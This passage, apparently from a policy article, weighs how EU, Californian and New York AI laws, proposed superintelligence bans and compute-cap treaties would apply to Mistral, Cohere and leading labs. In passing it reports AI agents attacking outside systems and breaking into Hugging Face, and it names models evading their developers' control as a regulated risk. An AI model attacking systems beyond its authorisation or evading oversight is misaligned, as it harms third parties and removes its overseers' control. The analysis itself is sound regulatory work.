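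The Code doesn't forbid open weights. According to GGI, an international network of professional firms, the guidance suggests precautions including staged access, vetted users, monitoring for misuse and limits on publishing a model's weights. Mistral staged access and vetted users for three weeks before it published the weights. To comply, it would have needed a good argument that the risks were acceptable without those precautions. It may have given the AI Office one, but outsiders can't tell, because the Code requires a signatory to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

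### What has the Commission done since August?

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

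The €15 million alternative makes the maximum fine a larger share of a small company's revenue. Mistral's 2025 revenue was about €200 million, and 3% of that is €6 million, so its maximum fine would be €15 million, or 7.5% of revenue. If Mistral reaches its target of €1 billion for 2026, the maximum the following year will be €30 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the EU, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about their additional duties. More than 30 companies received requests, and Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that most of the requests went to companies that weren't already in informal contact with the AI Office. A false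 or incomplete answer can itself lead to a fine.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, didn't name the companies, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, so it is unclear whether Mistral was among them.

Since then the Commission has concentrated on the two leading American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, after OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for such companies "to get their house in order", and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. By late November, Uuk writes, the Commission had asked both for more details, including how many incidents had happened and what the companies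 had changed. Nobody has reported a fine or a recall so far.

The investigation may expose a gap in the law. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, and some of the attacks came from models in testing. This gap would help a company that builds its most dangerous models in private, whether or not it says it is building AGI.

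In a recall, the Commission could order Mistral to switch off Large 4 on its own servers and take down the files, but this wouldn't affect the copies people have already downloaded.

### When the purpose of a product counts

A company's intentions do matter in the part of the AI Act that covers products rather than models. Some uses are "high-risk" because a mistake could seriously harm somebody. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the examples of software that sorts job applicants' CVs and software that scores people for credit. Whether a product counts as high-risk depends on its "intended purpose", which is what the company says the product is for in its instructions, contracts and advertising.

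Suppose Cohere sold a bank a tool for deciding who gets a loan. The product would be high-risk because of that purpose, even if the model inside it were small and harmless. If Cohere instead sold the bank a general assistant and the bank turned it into a loan-scoring tool, the bank would take on the main duties. In both cases, the law applies because of what the product is used for, regardless of Cohere's views on AGI.

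These rules don't apply yet. Amendments passed in 2026 delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point was. The amendments did not change the timetable for general-purpose models.

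The Act also doesn't apply to AI systems that a company supplies exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Mistral could therefore put a small model into a drone for the French army without meeting the Act's requirements for that system. It couldn't use this exemption for Large 4, which it also sells to banks.

### Do open models get an exemption?

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from preparing technical documentation for the AI Office or information for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model has systemic risk.

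Large 4 probably doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption even if its training stayed below 10²⁵ operations. To count as open source, a licence has to let people use, change and share the model freely. Mistral requires hosting companies to get a separate licence, and the Commission's 2025 guidelines list this kind of condition among those that disqualify a model. Mistral could get the exemption for a smaller model by dropping this condition, but cloud companies could then use that model to compete with Mistral.

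A bigger gap concerns people who retrain an open model. Under the same guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Large 4, a third would be about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 20 days on Mistral's whole cluster. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so a company could publish a version of Large 4 that complies with every request and have none of the duties of a systemic-risk developer.

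The threshold is sensibly meant to exempt small changes, so that a hospital that teaches a model some medical vocabulary doesn't have to write a report on nuclear weapons. But it measures only how much work someone did on the model, regardless of the work's purpose.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a total that includes any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer. Anyone who trains such a model must publish basic information about it before release and report serious safety incidents to the state. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a safety framework. The state can fine these larger developers up to $1 million per violation.

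These frameworks must cover catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as ones that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The possible causes include help with biological weapons, cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade their developers' control. As with the EU's Code, a company can't leave one of these out just because its chief executive thinks it is unrealistic.

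New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The amended version uses California's compute and revenue thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Mistral would also have to check Illinois's SB 315, but if it uses the same thresholds, the result for Large 4 will be the same.

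| Rules | When they apply | What triggers them | Do they cover Large 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Significant generality, with 10²³ FLOP as a guide | Yes |
| EU, systemic risk | Same dates | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation | Probably |
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Almost certainly not |
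| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | The same lines as California | Almost certainly not |

Mistral falls below SB 53's compute threshold, so its revenue doesn't matter yet. But it wants six times as much computing capacity within a year, and on the same assumptions as before, a cluster that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Its next big model could be its first to fall under the American laws. If Mistral also meets its 2026 revenue target, it will be above the $500 million threshold in 2027 and will have to publish the framework it promised in Seoul but never produced.

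Few models have crossed the American compute threshold so far. Epoch AI identified xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model in its data to do so, and projected that about 30 would have crossed it by the start of 2027. The threshold spares universities and small startups a lot of paperwork. Legislators also have a good reason to use compute, because a developer can predict it before training starts, while dangerous abilities may not appear until afterwards.

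Compute is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as developers learn to do more with less compute. Large 4 solved 93% of a set of hacking exercises, yet California's SB 53 treats it the same way as a simple chatbot. The EU partly addresses this problem by letting the Commission designate a capable model that falls below its compute threshold. SB 53 gives California no similar power, though it requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. Legislators would have to act on those recommendations.

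SB 53 has no exemption for open models, and publishing weights counts as releasing a model. By contrast, the White House's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 reportedly leaves out open-weight models. If so, it would exclude OpenAI's gpt-oss as well as Large 4, because the exclusion would depend on how a company releases a model, not on what the company hopes to build.

If the government tests only some models before release, open models should be among its priorities. CAISI can test an open model after release, as it did with Kimi K3, but by then the developer can no longer respond to a bad result by keeping the weights private.

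### Cohere's position

Cohere is a general-purpose developer under the AI Act, but it is less clear whether any of its models has systemic risk. Command A, its flagship from March 2025, has 111 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token. By the first formula, its training compute would have crossed 10²⁵ operations at about 15 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount for a model of that period, and 10²⁶ at about 150 trillion. Cohere hasn't said how many tokens it used, and its later models may have used more or less compute.

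The open-source exemption doesn't cover Cohere's Command A, because Cohere published the weights for non-commercial use only. Cohere is further than Mistral from California's $500 million revenue threshold. It reportedly ended 2025 with about $240 million in annual recurring revenue, less than half that amount. The purchase of Aleph Alpha will add revenue, though probably not enough to reach the threshold.

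Cohere may therefore be the company that these laws affect least, because of the size of its models more than its slogan, "ROI over AGI". Training a model ten times as large would bring it under the stricter rules even if it kept the slogan, and its legal duties would stay the same if it announced that it was building superintelligence but kept training the same models.

### When a company's own words count

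A company's statements and plans can still matter under these laws. Its description of a product helps determine whether the product is high-risk in the EU. Its plans for how much computing power to use in training also matter, because SB 53 covers a developer that has started training a model and intends to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and the AI Act requires notice as soon as a company knows it will cross 10²⁵ FLOP.

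SB 53 also forbids the developers it covers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. If the law covers Mistral next year, Mensch will have to be more careful about saying that there is nothing to fear because the company can always unplug its systems. The law protects statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so he could still argue that extinction is a fantasy. He would face more legal risk if he told the public that Mistral's own tests had found no serious danger when they had.

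## Would a ban on superintelligence reach a company that denies building it?

Campaigners and some legislators want to go further than current laws and ban superintelligence. A ban could forbid a company from trying to build it, from succeeding, or from using enough computing power to make success likely. Cohere says it isn't trying to build superintelligence, so it could easily escape the first kind of ban. But a strict enough limit on computing power could stop it from training the kind of model it already sells.

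### What the proposals would forbid

The best-known proposal, the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable. "Development" could mean the attempt to build it or the finished system. The accompanying paragraph describes the problem in terms of aims, saying that many leading companies have the "stated goal" of building superintelligence in the coming decade.

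A company could sign the statement without giving anything up, whether or not it is trying to build superintelligence. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reports that the chief executive of Z.ai signed, although the Future of Life Institute's reviewers counted Z.ai among the companies racing to build AGI or superintelligence. This isn't necessarily hypocritical, since a company may want everyone to stop but be unwilling to stop alone.

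*The Direct Institutional Plan*, by the campaign group ControlAI, comes closest to proposing a ban based on a developer's aim. It asks countries to ban "the deliberate development of superintelligence". A company that built superintelligence while trying to improve an office assistant could argue that it hadn't done so deliberately. But the plan would also prohibit precursors, including automated AI research and hacking, and require developers of advanced AI to get a licence. The ban on hacking abilities would threaten Mistral much more than the ban on superintelligence.

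In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban artificial superintelligence, whatever its developer's goals. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' office, quotes old promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or pause, so the two plainly had the leading labs in mind. But their ban would apply to any "person or entity".

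Sanders and Casar's first summary of their bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered AI that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that match or exceed people's across a broad range of tasks. Most people call AI that matches people AGI, so this definition would have banned AGI under the name "superintelligence". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors announced the bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra. If Brockman is right that Astra is AGI, the bill would have made it illegal.

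Three weeks later, the definition was narrower. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill's text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do it. Until a new federal department sets rules, the bill would halt work on systems that take 10²⁵ or more operations to train. Large 4 probably took more than that. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

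Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design weapons, deceive humans or modify the system's own functions. Read broadly, the part about deception would cover almost every chatbot on sale, including Cohere's, because any of them can write a convincing lie. But Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign the department should watch for, so it is unclear how much the bill would ban and how much it would only monitor.

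The bill could keep Mistral from offering a banned model to Americans, but not from training one in France. It is also unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*).

Draft treaties mostly limit compute. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed a worldwide ban on AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. Later suggestions for the limit include 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025).

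A much more detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence poses a serious risk of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would prohibit new training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a monitored facility. It would also restrict research into better algorithms, because developers could otherwise keep improving their models without using more compute.

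Mistral could not have trained Large 4 under this treaty. Mistral's cluster is roughly 600 times as powerful as the largest one the treaty would leave unmonitored, and on the earlier assumptions it would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in three and a half days. Cohere's Command A would have reached the limit after about 1.5 trillion tokens, a tenth of the usual amount for such a model. Even a small model with 8 billion parameters would need approval if its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

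This would stop a lot of work that nobody thinks is close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept this because nobody knows how much training would make a model dangerous, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They also argue that a treaty can't cover only the leaders, because they estimate that if the US and China stopped and nobody enforced the ban elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Mistral is an obvious candidate, and its doubts about AGI wouldn't slow it down.

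Britain's proposal is much vaguer so far. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
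- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

These terms contain no ban, no compute threshold and no test of what a developer is trying to build. As written, they would apply to Mistral as much as to OpenAI. Mistral might find the last term hardest to meet, because it can't restrict access to a model it has already published.

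AISI plans to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain wants an international agreement before it passes its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of the US and China.

### Companies change their goals

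A company's aim is a weak trigger for a ban, partly because the company can easily change it. Mistral said in May that it was working towards AGI, but in June its chief executive was again criticising the concept.

Meta's researchers disliked the term AGI when LeCun was its chief AI scientist. In January 2024 Zuckerberg said that Meta's long-term goal was to build general intelligence. In the summer of 2025 he set up Meta Superintelligence Labs, and LeCun announced his departure a few months later. A ban on pursuing AGI would probably have applied to Meta in 2025 but not in 2023, though the company trained large open-weight models in both years.

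Until October 2025, Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI kept it from pursuing AGI on its own. The two companies then renegotiated, and within weeks Microsoft changed its position and Suleyman announced a team to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". The old agreement reportedly enforced the restriction by capping the size of Microsoft's training runs, so two companies that understood the technology apparently chose to limit compute to keep one of them from building AGI.

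Leaders who clearly want very powerful AI have also rejected the term AGI. Altman called it sloppy while OpenAI was turning towards superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an October 2024 essay that he found the term imprecise and preferred "powerful AI", meaning AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. If a law banned the pursuit of AGI, Anthropic could cite this essay in its defence.

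A company could also seem to admit to breaking the ban when it hasn't. If it called all AI "superintelligence," as Trump has, it could advertise a spreadsheet assistant under that name.

Banning the aim of building AGI would also remove the evidence needed to enforce the ban. Companies talk about this aim now because it attracts investors and researchers. If doing so could lead to prosecution, they would stop, and outsiders would know less about their plans. A 2024 forum post, *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, raises the problem of how a law could define "trying to write an AGI".

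### Two promises that depended on the word

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. According to the charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years.

The charter names no outside judge, so OpenAI would decide whether the rival was close, whether it was careful enough, and what counted as AGI. If Anthropic had been 18 months from "powerful AI" in 2025, OpenAI could have said that this wasn't AGI and kept competing. If Brockman is right about Astra, no rival can reach AGI first, and the promise has expired without taking effect.

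Altman set out five new principles for OpenAI in spring 2026. According to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the document says that OpenAI expects to pause development to work with governments and others on serious safety problems. This is weaker than a commitment, but it doesn't depend on who reaches AGI first.

A lot of money also depended on what counted as AGI under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Under the original terms, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived. This gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration. The companies tried to fix this with the reported $100 billion profit test in 2023, and in October 2025 they agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration.

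In spring 2026 they dropped the clause. Transformer reports that Microsoft now keeps a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and receives a share of revenue through 2030. Under the old terms, Brockman's remark about Astra could have started a dispute worth billions of dollars. These companies had good lawyers and full access to the models, and they still chose to use dates instead. A regulator with less information would probably find the word even harder to use.

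### The best case for judging purpose

Other laws do judge purpose, and some work well because they don't rely on what the owner says. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and its type and quantity fit that purpose.

Phosgene, for example, killed many soldiers in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. Governments must declare any plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors can visit it. A company that stockpiled phosgene but made no plastics would have trouble convincing them that its intentions were peaceful. Because the treaty defines weapons by purpose, it also covers poisons invented after governments signed it. A law with a fixed list of dangerous AI techniques would soon be out of date.

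American drug regulators can also infer a product's intended use from its design, its advertising and how the company sells it, and that intended use largely determines whether the product is legally a drug. The Food and Drug Administration has warned websites that sold weight-loss drugs labelled "for research use only", because other material on the sites made it clear that customers would inject them. By the same logic, labelling a language model "for business use only" wouldn't settle what its developer was trying to build.

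For AI, the equivalent evidence would come from plans and spending. Investigators could ask how much compute a company has booked and whether its declared product needs that much. They could also check whether it trains its models to design AI experiments, and whether it has a target for automating research, as OpenAI does. A company's statements to investors would be especially useful, because lying to investors is itself risky.

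On this evidence, Mistral's planned sixfold expansion would make it look like a company pursuing very powerful AI. Cohere probably wouldn't look like one. A leading lab that stopped using the word AGI would gain nothing unless it also gave up its plans to automate research.

The comparison with chemicals fails on quantity, though. A plastics factory can use only so much phosgene, but no level of ability is clearly too high for a business assistant. A bank would happily buy software that outperformed all of its analysts. A company could therefore train a superintelligent model for an ordinary commercial purpose, and its spending would be consistent with that purpose. A purpose test would work better against a company that had reserved enough chips for a frontier model but claimed to be making an invoice sorter.

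*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that the law should impose strict liability for risky precursors, as in product safety and export controls, so that regulators can act before anyone is harmed. Liability would not depend on the developer's intentions or the final outcome. This is a good way to decide which systems a ban covers. It is less attractive when the penalty is up to 20 years in prison, as in the Sanders–Casar bill, because few people would want to jail a Cohere engineer whose office assistant turned out to be far more capable than anyone expected.

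The law could stop a dangerous system whatever its developer intended, and reserve prison for people who knew what they were building. The sponsors' summary may already suggest this approach, since it applies the penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban, and American criminal law usually requires intent for an attempt.

### What the other triggers would miss

Compute is the easiest trigger to apply before a model exists, but a fixed limit goes out of date quickly. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take only 10²⁵ in about two and a half years. The limit would miss a growing number of dangerous models, while still catching large ones that their developers had trained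 badly.

Governments could lower the compute limit as algorithms improve. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Miotti and a co-author propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review it. But each reduction would catch more companies like Cohere. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using compute only as a filter to decide which models deserve closer scrutiny, which seems better than using it to ban models outright.

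Tested ability is closer to what people fear, but a test can only identify a model after someone has trained it. It can also miss abilities that a model doesn't display, as CyberGym-E2E did with the closed models that refused its tasks. The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", from the Sanders–Casar summary, would help because testers would have to retrain a model to see what it could do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The phrase could also cover LeCun's "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which by definition could learn to outperform people at anything important.

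Ability tests would wrongly catch some useful products. A ban on hacking skills, as ControlAI proposes, could remove the tools hospitals use to find flaws in their own networks. A ban on help with biological weapons could cover models that design vaccines.

It is easy to observe how a company releases a model, since it can hardly publish weights in secret. But a rule triggered by open release would have missed the closed OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, and it would cover a harmless open model that sorts invoices. Open release is more useful for deciding when to test a model than for deciding whom to regulate. A 2025 Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, counts an open release as deployment. According to CongressDocket's summary, the bill applies above 10²⁶ operations, so it almost certainly wouldn't cover Large 4.

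Exempting small companies is a reasonable way to spare them paperwork, but a company's size is a poor measure of how dangerous its AI is. A revenue threshold would miss a well-funded startup with nothing to sell yet, as AMI Labs was in July. If revenue were the only test, the law would also cover a supermarket chain that trained a small model to predict milk sales.

| Trigger | Mistral | Cohere | Leading lab that drops the word "AGI" |
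|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim of building AGI | Depends on the month | No | No |
| Purpose, judged from conduct | Probably | Probably not | Yes |
| Training compute above 10²⁴ FLOP | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes |
| Training compute above 10²⁶ FLOP | Not yet | Probably not | Yes |
| Strong hacking ability in tests | Probably | Unknown | Yes |
| Public weights | Yes | Yes | Only for some models |
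| Revenue above $500 million | Perhaps for 2026 | Probably not yet | Yes |

The stated aim is the only trigger in the table that a leading lab could escape by changing how it describes its work. The other triggers have different faults, so it makes sense to use them for different purposes. A law could use compute to decide which models need testing, and test results to decide which ones to prohibit. It could also require those tests before a developer publishes any weights. Under such a law, Cohere's next model would get the same tests as any other model of that size, even if the company kept its slogan.
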